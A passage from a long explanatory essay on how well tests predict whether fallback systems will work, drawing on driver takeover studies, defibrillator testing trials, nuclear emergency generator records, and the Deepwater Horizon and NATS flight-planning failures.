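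Suppose that drivers succeed 95% of the time when looking up and 50% when looking down, and that half of them are looking down when the request comes. Out of 1,000 drivers, a camera would flag the 500 looking down as unready. Those 500 would include 250 of the 275 drivers who would fail, but the other 250 would succeed. That is accurate enough for a reminder to look up, but if the car stopped for every flagged driver, half of the stops would be unnecessary.

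Drivers can also look at the road without understanding what is happening on it. The 2021 review cites an experiment in which even drivers who were watching the road drifted out of their lane after a silent failure. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study, the most important personal ability for a successful takeover was working memory, which a camera can't measure.

The driver's behavior after the request may be a better guide. In their 2026 analysis, Gaspar and colleagues found that how soon drivers first glanced at the road and how soon they first put a hand on the wheel both predicted success. A car could start slowing down if the driver hasn't looked up after a few seconds, instead of waiting the full ten.

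Validating any of these checks in service would require records of both the driver's state and the outcome. Wang and Zhou's clips show the road and the driver's inputs, but not the driver's eyes. A manufacturer could also issue occasional takeover requests when there is no hazard, as a proof test. At one request a month, collecting 299 results from one driver would take 25 years, but a fleet of 10,000 cars would produce 10,000 results in a month. These would give a good estimate of how often drivers respond, but not of how well they cope with a real hazard. Too many tests could also teach drivers to ignore requests.

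### Remote operators

A remote operator starts out knowing even less about the situation than a driver who has been reading, because they may have been helping a different vehicle a moment earlier. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how quickly people understand traffic on a screen. Thirty-four participants watched animated clips lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed where the other cars had been. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. The experiment was about drivers, but remote operators face much the same task, with added video delay and a limited view.

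That is too slow for an emergency, so a remote operator can be a fallback only for a vehicle that can first stop or wait safely by itself.

Robotics researchers use a simple formula for how many vehicles one person can serve:

(time between requests / time to handle a request) + 1

If each vehicle runs for two hours between requests and each request takes two minutes, one operator could handle 61 vehicles. But the operator would never have a free moment, and any irregularity would create a queue. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, simulated one operator with several drones. Including the time that drones spend waiting reduced the predicted number by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation and were slow to notice that a drone needed them.

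A reduction of 67% would leave the operator with about 20 vehicles. The operator would then be busy only a third of the time, but about three in ten requests would still arrive while they were helping another vehicle. These figures assume that vehicles need help independently. A blackout could make many vehicles request help at once, as happened in San Francisco, where requests overloaded Waymo's remote staff. If all 20 vehicles did so, the last would wait 38 minutes.

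## Randomised trials of testing implanted defibrillators

Engineers test fallbacks because they expect testing to make failures rarer when the fallbacks are needed. Cardiologists have run experiments to check this for one fallback, the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD). Surgeons place this device in the chest of people at risk of sudden cardiac death. It monitors the heartbeat and automatically delivers a shock if the heart beats dangerously fast or goes into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that pumps no blood. An ICD can go years without being needed. *Defibrillation threshold testing current status*, a 2020 review, describes one group of patients in which about 14% received a justified shock within three years.

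### Provoking the emergency

Doctors used to test a defibrillator at the end of the implantation. They sedated the patient, provoked fibrillation with rapid electrical pulses or a small, precisely timed shock, and waited for the device to stop it. Bänsch explains in *Defibrillation Testing During Defibrillator Implantation* that the test is meant to check whether the shock circuit works, whether the device detects the rhythm and whether the shock is strong enough to end it. The test therefore exercises the trigger as well as the shock, unlike many tests of industrial fallbacks. If the device failed, doctors could move its wire, reverse the direction of the current or add an electrode, and then test again.

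The test shock is weaker than the one the device would use in an emergency. Any shock stops fibrillation only with a certain probability, so a single success at full strength would be weak evidence. But stronger shocks generally work better, so a success with a weaker shock is better evidence that the full-strength shock will work. According to *Is the Interpretation of SIMPLE that Simple?* (Knight, 2014), one success at 14 joules (J) predicts an adequate margin for a device that can deliver 31 J. An ICD is more like a bridge than like software in this way, because passing a harder test is evidence about easier conditions.

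### Two trials without the test

*Cardioverter defibrillator implantation without induction of ventricular fibrillation* (Healey, Hohnloser and colleagues, 2015) reports the largest trial, SIMPLE. The researchers randomly assigned 2,500 patients at 85 hospitals in 18 countries to implantation with or without the test, and didn't tell the patients which they had received. A device passed if it stopped fibrillation once at 17 J or twice at 21 J. Otherwise, the doctors had to revise the system. The doctors set every device, tested or not, to deliver 31 J in a real emergency.

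The main outcome was a death from a rhythm disturbance or a shock that failed to stop a real episode. Over an average of 3.1 years, this happened to 90 of the 1,247 untested patients (7.2%) and 104 of the 1,253 tested ones (8.3%). The published abstract labels these percentages "per year", but they are totals for the whole period. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of these events in untested patients with the rate in tested ones, was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.14).

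SIMPLE was a non-inferiority trial, so the researchers decided in advance how much worse the untested group could do before they would call the test necessary. Their limit was a hazard ratio of 1.5, and the whole confidence interval was below it. The result makes it unlikely that leaving out the test raises the rate of these events by more than about 14%. It doesn't show that testing makes devices worse, since the difference could easily be due to chance.

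Most of the events in this outcome were deaths, which makes it less sensitive to testing. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Shockless IMPLant Evaluation* (2015), 5.2% of untested and 5.8% of tested patients died from a rhythm disturbance, while only 2.2% and 3.0% had a failed shock. Bänsch cites a post-mortem study of ICDs in which failure to stop fibrillation caused only a quarter of sudden deaths. If the same was true in SIMPLE, testing could not have prevented most of the deaths counted in the outcome. Including them would move the hazard ratio towards 1 and make non-inferiority easier to show. However, failed shocks alone were also slightly less common in the untested group.

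Bänsch, Bonnemeier and colleagues (2015) measured the fallback more directly in the NORDIC ICD trial, reported in *Intra-operative defibrillation testing and clinical shock efficacy in patients with implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*. They randomised 1,077 patients and recorded how often the first shock stopped a real episode. The devices sent in records automatically so that a patient's death would not hide a failed shock. Doctors set all devices to 40 J, whatever the test had shown.

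BIOTRONIK's *NORDIC ICD Trial Calls Defibrillation Testing during ICD Implantation into Question* (2015), a press release from the trial's sponsor, gives first-shock success rates of 97.1% without the test and 94.1% with it. The first shock's probability of failure on demand (PFD) was thus 0.029 in untested patients and 0.059 in tested ones. The confidence interval for this difference of 3.0 percentage points ran from 9.0 points in favour of leaving out the test to 3.0 points against. The trial's limit was 10 points against leaving it out, which seems generous for a device that saves lives, but the result was well inside that limit.

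Testing also harmed some patients. In SIMPLE, about 1% of tested patients needed chest compressions or an unplanned breathing tube, compared with 0.1% of untested patients (Pellegrini 2015, *SIMPLE Is Better*). Nobody in the trial died as a direct result of testing. In NORDIC, 17.6% of tested and 13.9% of untested patients had a serious complication of the procedure within 30 days, a difference that could be due to chance. The 2020 review cites large registries in which testing caused a major complication in 0.17–0.4% of patients and killed 0.016–0.07%.

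### Replacing the test with an X-ray

Neither trial covered subcutaneous ICDs, which surgeons place entirely under the skin, with no wire in the heart. These devices need stronger shocks, up to 80 J, and work less well if fat lies beneath them or they sit too far forward. Both problems are visible on a chest X-ray, and the PRAETORIAN score combines them into one number. *PRAETORIAN DFT Trial*, a summary by Boston Scientific, the manufacturer that funded the trial, reports that 99% of devices with a score below 90 passed the shock test in an early analysis.

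Knops, Marquie and colleagues published the trial's main results in 2026 in *Subcutaneous Defibrillator Implantation With or Without Defibrillation Test*. They followed 965 patients for a median of 41 months. The first shock for a real episode failed in 1.7% of the untested patients and 2.3% of the tested ones. The difference was −0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to 1.4, which was below the limit of 3 points.

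These percentages correspond to about 8 patients in one group and 11 in the other, so the trial could not rule out a moderate loss of protection. At the unfavourable end of the interval, skipping the test would raise the share of patients with a failed first shock from 2.3% to 3.7%. The percentages are not PFDs, because most patients never needed a shock. If one in ten did, a failure in 2% of all patients would mean a failed first shock for one in five of those who needed a shock, though some would have had several episodes.

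Complications in the first 30 days affected 4.8% of tested and 1.7% of untested patients. But the untested group still had X-rays scored to check the device's position. All but 24 of the 483 patients scored below 90, and the protocol called for a shock test in anyone who scored higher. The trial therefore supports replacing a risky test with a harmless inspection, but it gives no direct evidence about implanting these devices without checking their position.

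Guidelines changed after the first two trials. Before them, the standard advice was to test at implantation, although Healey said in The Hospitalist's *Defibrillation testing at ICD placement did not reduce failed shocks* that Canadian doctors already skipped the test in about 80% of cases. By 2020, guidelines no longer recommended routine testing for devices on the left side of the chest with a wire through a vein. They still considered it reasonable for devices on the right side and for replacements, and recommended it for devices under the skin, mainly because nobody had shown that skipping it was safe. *Integration of PRAETORIAN Score, Defibrillation Testing and Follow-Up Outcomes* (Schiavone, Gasperetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the recommendation for devices under the skin as still in force. Boston Scientific is reviewing its advice to test in light of PRAETORIAN-DFT.

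### The most a single test can gain

A test can improve a fallback only if some devices fail it and someone corrects them. Let f be the share of devices that would fail and could be corrected. Let p₁ be the PFD of those devices on real demands if nobody corrects them, and p₀ their PFD after correction. Testing then reduces the average PFD by

f × (p₁ − p₀)

Testing can lower the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by at most f, the fraction of tested systems that doctors revise. In three studies that the 2020 review describes, doctors revised 1.4%, 2% and 3.9% of the systems they tested, so testing could have lowered the PFD by at most 0.014, 0.02 and 0.039 respectively.

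The real gain is probably much smaller, because a device that fails at 21 J may still succeed at 31 J. If f is 0.025 and correction lowers the PFD of the first shock in those devices from 0.3 to 0.1, testing everyone would lower the average PFD by 0.005, for example from 0.090 to 0.085. A trial would need about 50,000 real episodes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. Before the results were known, Bänsch suspected that no randomised trial would ever be large enough to settle the question completely.

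If 1,000 patients were tested, 25 would have a device that fails. Three or four of those 25 would need a shock within three years, and correcting their devices would prevent fewer than one failed first shock. Based on SIMPLE's figures, testing all 1,000 would cause about nine extra cases in which a patient needs chest compressions or an unplanned breathing tube. A failed shock is more dangerous than a breathing tube, but the device can usually deliver another shock.

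A more favourable calculation, cited in the 2020 review, starts from the estimate that ICDs prevent death in 7–8% of patients. If 2.5% of devices fail the test, and those devices would otherwise have saved nobody, testing saves

0.025 × 0.075 = 0.0019

or about one life per 500 tests. That is close to an upper limit, and the highest registry estimate of deaths from the test itself is one in about 1,400.

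Knight reports that about 10% of the patients in SIMPLE had high thresholds at implantation, meaning that their hearts needed unusually strong shocks. That figure doesn't fit an explanation based only on rare failures. If f was near 0.1, testing could have helped, so the lack of any visible benefit suggests that p₁ was not much higher than p₀, and that many devices that did badly in the test would have stopped real episodes. Knight suggests two reasons: spontaneous rhythms may be easier to stop than provoked ones, and a second shock may often work where the first has failed.

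### Provoked and real episodes

The test takes place under sedation, with the patient in the best condition doctors can arrange. Real episodes may follow a heart attack, worsening heart failure or a salt imbalance, which could make them harder to stop. But most real episodes are fast, regular rhythms rather than fibrillation, which should make them easier to stop. A pass or failure in the operating room is therefore imperfect evidence of how the device will perform in a real episode.

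Defibrillators implanted under the skin can fail much more often in real episodes than in tests. In a European registry described in *Safety, Efficacy and Evidence Base for Use of the Subcutaneous Implantable Cardioverter*, devices failed to stop provoked fibrillation in 0.2% of tests. In real episodes, the first shock failed 11.5% of the time, and in 5 of 192 episodes (2.6%) the device did not succeed within the five shocks available. These figures exclude clusters of episodes in quick succession.

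The failures of repeat shocks were also far from independent. If each shock had failed 11.5% of the time regardless of the others, five in a row would have failed in about one episode in 50,000, but the actual rate was one in 38. Presumably some episodes are hard to end with any shock, just as some inputs are hard for every version of a program to handle correctly.

A test at implantation can't detect later changes. *Elective Generator Replacement of the Subcutaneous Implantable Defibrillator* reports that average electrical resistance to the shock rose from 81.5 ohms at implantation to 98.1 ohms when the device was due for replacement, and that resistance was higher in patients whose test shock failed. The first shock still succeeded about as often at replacement (85%) as at implantation (87%). *Subcutaneous implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*, which gives long-term results from the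 registry, also found no decline over five years, but mentions another group of patients in which 5 of 25 devices failed a test at replacement. Whether these devices get worse with age is still disputed.

### When another system could skip its test

These trials give reason to question a test when few units would fail it, a unit that failed would probably still cope with a real demand, the test itself is dangerous, and safer checks can find most of the serious faults. An ICD can measure the resistance of its shock circuit without provoking fibrillation, and a strong enough signal during normal rhythm reliably predicts that it will detect fibrillation. Pellegrini would still consider the full test for patients who have a recalled wire or are starting a drug that makes the heart harder to shock.

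Smoke alarms meet almost none of these conditions. Pressing the test button harms nobody, and about 16% of households in the CPSC survey had no working alarm. If a test led each of those households to fix an alarm, the share left unprotected could fall by up to 16 percentage points, about 30 times the gain in the ICD example.

The trials also provide little evidence about how often to repeat a test. They compared one test at installation with none, so they can't show whether regular tests help a fallback that decays while idle. Almost all of the long-life alarms in Dallas might have passed on the day firefighters installed them, but only 27% worked in the sixth-year group. Most of the benefit of testing equipment like that comes from later tests.

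Software also differs in that one failed test can lead to a correction in a whole fleet. When an ICD fails its test, the doctor corrects only that patient's device, but when an automated vehicle fails to stop after losing a sensor, the manufacturer may find an error that every vehicle in the fleet shares. The bound still holds if f is the probability that the shared program has a fault the test would reveal, but the cost of the test is spread over all the vehicles. Testing every new version could therefore be worthwhile even if repeating the same test on each vehicle added little.

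## Operating records of emergency generators

Nobody is likely to run a randomised trial on most fallbacks. The next best evidence is a long record of how a fallback performed in tests and when it was actually needed. US nuclear plants have such a record for their emergency diesel generators. A plant needs electricity even after its reactor shuts down, because pumps must keep removing heat from the fuel. It normally gets this power from the grid or its own main generator, and most plants have at least two diesel generators in case both fail.

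When the voltage drops on a line that supplies safety equipment, a diesel generator should start automatically, reach full speed and connect to the line. A device called a sequencer then switches the equipment on in stages, because a sudden full load could stall the engine. The generator must keep running until normal power returns, which can take hours.

### How 50 failures became 0.044

Grant, Poloski and colleagues (1996), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Power System Reliability 1987–1993*, studied 144 generators at plants that had to report failures in tests as well as in real demands. They counted 50 failures in 181 unplanned demands and 682 of the full tests that plants run about every 18 months. From these they estimated a 0.044 probability that a generator would fail to supply its equipment for a full eight hours.

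Dividing 50 by the total of 863 gives 0.058 instead. That calculation is wrong because a generator can fail in three ways, each with its own number of opportunities, and because operators can sometimes restart a failed generator in time to help:

| Type of failure | Failures | Opportunities | Probability in eight hours | Probability that operators can't restart it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
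| Doesn't start or take load | 19 | 1,545 starts | 0.012 | 0.83 | 0.010 |
| Stops while running | 28 | 844 runs | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| Out of service for maintenance | 3 | 112 real demands | 0.031 | – | 0.031 |

There are more starts than tests because each full test includes two starts. The maintenance figure uses only real demands, since plants don't test a generator while it is undergoing maintenance. It also leaves out demands that came while the reactor was shut down, when plants do much of their maintenance. Generators were out of service in eight of those 83 demands.

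The probability of stopping depends on how long the generator has been running. Grant and colleagues found a failure rate of 0.025 per hour in the first half hour, 0.0018 from then until the 14th hour, and 0.00025 after that. For eight hours, this gives

0.5 × 0.025 + 7.5 × 0.0018 = 0.026

The restart figures come from only five cases. During real demands, operators restarted all three generators that had stopped while running, but neither of the two that had failed to start. Without any restarts, the total would be 0.069.

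Maintenance accounts for about two thirds of the 0.044 total. The maintenance estimate depends on three events, so the 90% interval for the total is wide, from 0.016 to 0.083. More successful tests could not have reduced the uncertainty in the maintenance estimate, because a test shows only whether a generator works when it is available.

### Why the monthly tests didn't count

Plants also test each generator about once a month, but Grant and colleagues left these tests out of their estimate. In a typical monthly test, staff start the generator by hand, connect it to the plant's normal supply and run it for about an hour. This doesn't test the automatic start circuits or the sequencer.

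The monthly tests would have made the generators look more reliable than they were. The full tests found 44 failures. There were about 18 times as many monthly tests, which would have found about 790 failures if they had been equally good at finding faults, but they found 78. Of these, 56 were failures to start in roughly 12,300 tests, a rate of 0.5%, compared with 1.2% per start in the full tests. In the full tests, more than two thirds of the failures that occurred while a generator was running came after the first hour, when a monthly test would already have ended.

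The full tests predicted well how often generators would start in real demands. Generators failed to start in 17 of 1,364 test starts (1.2%) and 2 of 181 real demands (1.1%). But with only two real failures, the 95% confidence interval for the real-demand failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.9%.

Even the full tests differ from an emergency, because during their 24-hour run the generator shares the load with the grid instead of supplying the equipment alone. The causes of failure may differ too. Electrical or control faults accounted for all five failures to start or keep running in real demands, but only about half of the failures in tests. If the causes were the same, the chance of five out of five would be about 4%, so this evidence is only suggestive.

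### Comparison with the plants' own estimates

The plants' own risk assessments gave similar results for an eight-hour run. Without restarts, the average probability of failure was 0.061 in the assessments and 0.069 in the records. Both gave 0.012 for failure to start, but the assessments had a lower figure for maintenance, 0.021 compared with 0.031.

The assessments were much too pessimistic about whether generators would keep running for 24 hours. They gave an average probability of 0.13 that a generator would stop in that time, against 0.040 from the records. (The study's official summary, *Emergency Diesel Generator Executive Summary*, calls this a factor of 30, but it is about three.) Most assessments had applied one hourly failure rate to the whole day, although the records showed that a generator is much less likely to stop once it has run for half an hour.

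The error about maintenance mattered more for regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had set each plant a generator reliability target of 0.95 or 0.975, assuming that maintenance and testing would make a generator unavailable only 0.7% of the time. When maintenance is ignored, the average reliability estimates met the target for all 44 reactors assigned 0.95 and for 18 of the 19 assigned 0.975. When it is included, 40 of the 44 still met their target, but none of the 19 did.

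Estimates for single plants need care because each plant has few demands on its generators. At Catawba 1 in South Carolina, generators failed in 3 of 13 demands, or 23%. Grant and colleagues combined this record with the industry's and estimated a failure rate of 5.8%. Combining the records reduces the effect of chance failures, but it could also make a bad generator look nearly average.

### Failures outside the estimate

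The 0.044 figure leaves out three real demands in which a single fault cut off the normal supply and prevented the generator from replacing it. In two of them, workers testing equipment during a shutdown removed the wrong fuses. The normal supply disconnected and the generator started, but the sequencer could no longer detect voltage, so it didn't switch on the equipment. Restoring power took more than two hours each time. In the third, a failed chip in the sequencer had the same effect, and the equipment had no power for seven hours.

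Grant and colleagues excluded these events because of how the failures arose. But they matter for estimating readiness, because the same fault caused both the demand for the generator and its failure.

The estimate also leaves out failures during the return to normal, which made up about a third of the failures that tests found. In an emergency start, the controls bypass some of the engine's protective shutdowns, such as the one for low cooling-water pressure. These shutdowns become active again when operators reset the emergency signal. If the engine has a problem that would trigger one of them and the grid is not yet reconnected, the reset can stop the engine and cut off the power a second time.

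### The current figures

Idaho National Laboratory still tracks these generators for the NRC. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, used data up to 2022 and compared real demands with the industry's average failure rates, which come mostly from tests. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, extends the yearly counts to 2024. Adding up the last five years gives the second column below:

| Type of failure | All demands, 2020–2024 | Real demands, 2003–2022 | Failures expected in those real demands |
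|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't start | 38 in 19,293 starts (0.20%) | 0 in 597 | 1.3 |
| Doesn't take load or run for an hour | 34 in 16,746 attempts (0.20%) | 1 in 347 | 1.1 |
| Stops after the first hour | 24 in 36,781 hours (0.065% per hour) | 4 in 5,346 hours | 6.3 |

The expected numbers are based on slightly older averages of 0.22%, 0.33% and 0.12% per hour. Real demands produced no more failures than expected, and Ma concludes that the results are consistent with these averages.

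These results are good evidence against a large gap between tests and real demands, but not against a moderate one. With no failures in 597 starts, the true failure rate in real demands could still be 0.5%, more than twice the average. One failure in 347 attempts to take load is compatible with a rate of 1.4%, about four times the average. The evidence about running is stronger, because the failure rate after the first hour is unlikely to be more than one and a half times the average.

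These failure counts also exclude the sequencer, which was involved in several of the real failures before 1994, so they would leave out a case in which the generator worked but a faulty sequencer left the pumps without power. The 2025 study does include the sequencer in its models of whole emergency power systems.

Failures to start appear to have fallen from 1.2% to 0.2% since the first study, but much of the drop comes from a change in what analysts count. The newer figures cover about 16 starts per generator each year, so they must include the monthly tests that Grant and colleagues left out. The old monthly tests are a fairer baseline. Generators failed to start or to run for an hour in about 0.6% of them, and the equivalent figure for 2020–2024 is 0.4%. The generators have probably improved, but much less than sixfold.

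Maintenance is still the largest contribution. In 2020–2024, the average generator was out of service for 1.3% of the time that its reactor was operating. Without restarts, the probability of failure over eight hours is now about

0.0020 + 0.0020 + 7 × 0.00065 + 0.013 = 0.022

and maintenance accounts for about 60% of it. Operators can't count on repairing a generator in time either. Ma's 2023 study judged that staff had recovered only about one failed generator in 15, and half of the unplanned outages lasted longer than about 15 hours.

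These averages hide some poor performers. Seven generators from two manufacturers had 63 failures between them, where the industry's average rates predicted 21.

### More tests after failures

A plant can't wait for a national study to find out that one of its generators is getting worse. Under an earlier testing rule, a generator that had failed twice in its last 20 demands had to undergo more frequent tests. The chance of reaching that threshold depends on the generator's probability of failure on demand (PFD):

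| PFD | Chance of two or more failures in 20 demands |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 26% |
| 0.10 | 61% |
| 0.20 | 93% |

The rule is useful for spotting a serious decline. It usually catches a generator that fails one time in five and rarely troubles one that fails one time in a hundred. But it can't show that a generator meets the 0.95 target. Even 20 successes in a row leave a 95% upper bound on the PFD of

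1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14

so the generator's reliability could be as low as 0.86. Demonstrating 0.95 with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row, or almost five years of monthly tests. A generator that passes them all has still shown nothing about its sequencer or about the second hour of running.

The extra tests could also make a generator worse. Plants' operating rules typically required an engine to reach full speed within about ten seconds, and engineers became concerned that such fast starts from cold were wearing engines out. If so, requiring more tests after failures could cause more wear and therefore more failures, which would lead to still more tests. Going from monthly to weekly tests cuts the average time a failure stays hidden from two weeks to half a week, but it quadruples the number of starts.

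A test start causes less wear if the engine is warmed first and brought up to speed gradually, but it is also less like an emergency, when the engine has to start fast with no preparation. Plants therefore still need some fast starts, but not necessarily every month.

### Testing generators together or in turn

A plant with two generators can test both on the same day or stagger the tests, for example testing one at the start of the month and the other in the middle. Staggering finds shared faults sooner. Suppose both generators receive bad fuel. If staff test both once a month on the same day, the fault stays hidden for two weeks on average. If they stagger the tests and check the second generator whenever the first one fails, it stays hidden for one week on average.

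Staggering also changes how analysts should read the record. Suppose that a group of plants tests pairs of generators 1,000 times each and records 18 failures of one generator and one shared failure of both:

- **Tested together:** the plants had 1,000 chances to find a shared failure, so its estimated probability is 1/1,000. The shared event counts as two of the 20 generator failures, so the beta factor (the share of a generator's failures that also disable the other) is 2/20, or 10%.
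- **Tested in turn:** the plants had 2,000 chances to find a shared failure, because either generator's test could reveal it. Its estimated probability is 1/2,000. Of the 19 occasions on which a test found a failure, one was shared, so the beta factor is 1/19, or about 5%.

The same list of failures therefore gives estimates that differ by a factor of two. An analyst who doesn't know the test schedule can't tell which is right. The second calculation also assumes that staff check the other generator immediately. If they wait for its scheduled test, a shared fault may appear in the record as two separate failures two weeks apart.

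Plants can't run the full test on all their generators at once, so Grant and colleagues looked for similar failures during the same refuelling outage. They found four common-cause events in 297 rounds of testing and none in 39 real demands on several generators. Together, these records give a probability of about 0.012 per demand for a common-cause event. If generators failed independently, the probability of both generators in a given pair failing to start or run would be about (0.012 + 0.026)², or 0.0014. The comparison is rough, since some plants had more than two generators and one of the four events affected only the return to normal, but it suggests that shared causes account for most failures of more than one generator.

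Extra generators help less than they would if generators failed independently. In the 2025 study's models, the probability that emergency power fails during a 24-hour demand is 0.0030 at plants that need one generator out of two, and 0.00045 at plants that need one out of four or more. At the average failure rates the models use, a single generator fails in about 4.8% of such demands, so four independent generators would all fail in about five per million. The modelled figure of 0.00045 is about 85 times higher, partly because of common-cause failures and partly because the generators depend on other equipment, such as cooling pumps and batteries.

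### Portable generators

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, US plants also acquired portable generators and pumps, which staff can bring in if the permanent equipment fails. An emergency could require these machines to run for days, but staff rarely run them for long, so their records can provide much more evidence about whether they will start than about whether they will keep running.

Suppose plants start portable generators 500 times without a failure and run them for half an hour each time. That is good evidence that the generators fail to start less than 0.6% of the time. But they ran for only 250 hours in total, so the rate of failure while running could still be as high as 1.2% per hour. At that rate, a generator would have a 58% chance of stopping within three days.

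The permanent generators' falling failure rate is not a good reason for more optimism, because it comes from different machines. Even for the permanent generators, Grant and colleagues declined to extend their estimate to 72 hours, the time one plant's risk assessment assumed its generators might have to run, because their tests had lasted only 24 hours.

A few long runs under full load would reveal major problems, such as an engine that overheats after five hours, but they wouldn't establish a low failure rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a portable generator has less than a 5% chance of stopping in three days would take 59 three-day runs without a failure, or about 4,200 hours. Plants could pool their results to reach that total if their machines and maintenance are similar. Each run would also need to begin with staff fetching, connecting and refuelling the generator, because permanent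 generators don't need most of those steps and their records don't cover them.

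## Investigations of fallbacks that failed

Unlike failure counts such as those for diesel generators, investigations of single failures can show how a fallback came to be broken and why nobody noticed. The five cases here involve a blowout preventer, an air traffic control system, a rocket and two robotaxi fleets.

### Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed, should have sealed the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) examines why it didn't.

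The last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drillpipe and close off the well. An automatic function called the deadman should trigger the ram when three things happen together: the rig's power and communications fail, the preventer's two control pods lose contact with each other, and hydraulic pressure from the rig is lost. The explosion probably caused all three.

The deadman's design had plenty of redundancy. The blue pod and the yellow pod each held two computers, and any one of the four could complete the sequence alone. Each computer had its own 9-volt battery, but the two computers in each pod shared a 27-volt battery that powered the valves.

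Several wires in the blue pod were missing, broken or in the wrong place. The Board believes that the pod therefore registered a loss of power and communications as soon as the crew armed the deadman. The pod then ran on its 27-volt battery while monitoring the hydraulic pressure, and the battery was flat before the accident.

The yellow pod had a wiring fault in the valve that closes the ram. Either of the valve's two coils can open it, but somebody had connected them so that their magnetic fields cancelled out when both were on, which kept the valve shut. That should have disabled the second pod too. But one of the pod's 9-volt batteries was also failing, and in the cold water on the seabed it probably couldn't run its computer. Only one coil received current, so the valve opened and the deadman worked.

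The ram still didn't seal the well. The drillpipe had buckled and lay partly outside the blades, which punctured it instead of cutting through it. Minutes earlier, the crew had stopped the flow by closing a different ram around the outside of the pipe, and the puncture let the oil out again. According to the Board, closing that ram had probably caused the buckling by creating a large pressure difference between the inside and the outside of the pipe. Earlier investigators disagreed about whether the deadman worked that day, and the Board concedes that the evidence can't rule out every other account.

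If the Board is right, the stage that finally broke was the fourth, strength for the situation. The earlier stages held only by luck.

#### What the crew tested

The crew tested the preventer's routine functions every week, including closing the blind shear ram at low pressure. The deadman closes the ram at high pressure, through a different valve. No US rule required a test of closing the ram this way, and neither regulations nor industry guidance called for a test of the deadman itself. A study for the US regulator had warned in 2003 that a broken deadman would show no sign of a fault until it failed in an emergency.

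A simple bench test would have found the yellow pod's fault. The manufacturer, Cameron, and the rig's owner, Transocean, had procedures for testing rebuilt valves with both coils switched on together. The faulty valve would have failed that test, though it would have passed with either coil alone. The Board found no record that anyone had done the test.

Cameron's factory test would also have exposed the blue pod. The tester runs the deadman through each of the four computers separately, first cutting the electricity and checking for 30 seconds that nothing happens, then cutting the hydraulic pressure, which should start the sequence within 15 seconds. The tester then repeats the test, cutting the hydraulic pressure first. With the blue pod's wiring, the sequence would have started too early.

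US rules now require a test of the whole deadman, but the Board warns that Deepwater Horizon's preventer could have passed one while its batteries were fresh. The test succeeds if any of the four computers works. Suppose that each computer has an even chance of being broken, independently of the others. The whole system would still pass

1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

of the time, and the crew would see the same result with one working computer as with four.

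None of these tests would have revealed that the ram couldn't cut an off-centre pipe. Crews test blind shear rams without a pipe in the way, partly because cutting one can damage the ram. To find this out, someone would have had to try the ram on bent pipe onshore, or calculate the force needed to cut it. The Board's calculations after the accident showed that the ram wasn't strong enough. It also couldn't reliably cut the thicker pipe that the crew had used on every earlier day of drilling, even if that pipe was perfectly centred.

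The investigators' own tests also went wrong at first. The switches on their equipment for choosing one coil or both worked in reverse, so selecting one turned on both, and selecting both turned on only one. Several published reports therefore concluded that the faulty valve worked with both coils on, but later tests showed that it did not.

### One flight plan, two identical systems

On 28 August 2023, a holiday Monday, Britain lost its automatic processing of flight plans for about six hours. According to the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and cost a total of £75–100 million.

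The failure began with a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The software at NATS, which runs UK air traffic control, had to work out where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point and then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. The first two candidates weren't in that plan. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

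The aircraft now seemed to leave Britain before it arrived. The primary system shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup, which ran the same software, took over immediately, received the same plan and shut itself down too. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

The trigger and the switch therefore worked, and the backup started. It then failed because its input included what had stopped the primary, a simple example of the coincident software failures that Knight and Leveson studied. NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware failures. Its separate power supply, data feed and equipment room did not prevent this failure.

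#### The slower fallbacks

NATS had two more fallbacks behind the backup. The system that supplies controllers with flight data always holds the next four hours of flight plans, and staff can type in plans by hand. Stored plans go out of date as aircraft change their routes and times, so NATS needed flight restrictions after about two and a half hours. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour, while the computers handled about 800 an hour in a busy period.

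NATS estimated that enough staff to provide 80% of the automatic capacity would have cost £10.75 million a year. On cost alone, that might be worthwhile if a failure like this one happened more often than about once in seven to nine years. But so much typing would also introduce more errors, and the panel agreed that the staffing was not justified on either safety or cost grounds.

Restoring the system was also difficult. A message system kept the unprocessed plan at the front of its queue and resent it whenever engineers reconnected the software, which promptly shut down again. The engineer qualified to do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted the supplier only after four hours, and the supplier's engineers then found a solution in about half an hour.

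The shutdown worked as a safety measure, and NATS found no safety incidents that day as a result of the failure. The fallback for stopping bad data worked, but the one for keeping aircraft flying did not, and the two need separate evidence.

#### Fifteen million successes

The software had processed over 15 million flight plans since 2018 without causing a delay. That record establishes, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about one in 5 million plans. NATS was processing roughly 8,300 plans a day, so the record was compatible with a shutdown every 20 months. It also contained almost no evidence about how the backup would respond to a plan that had stopped the primary.

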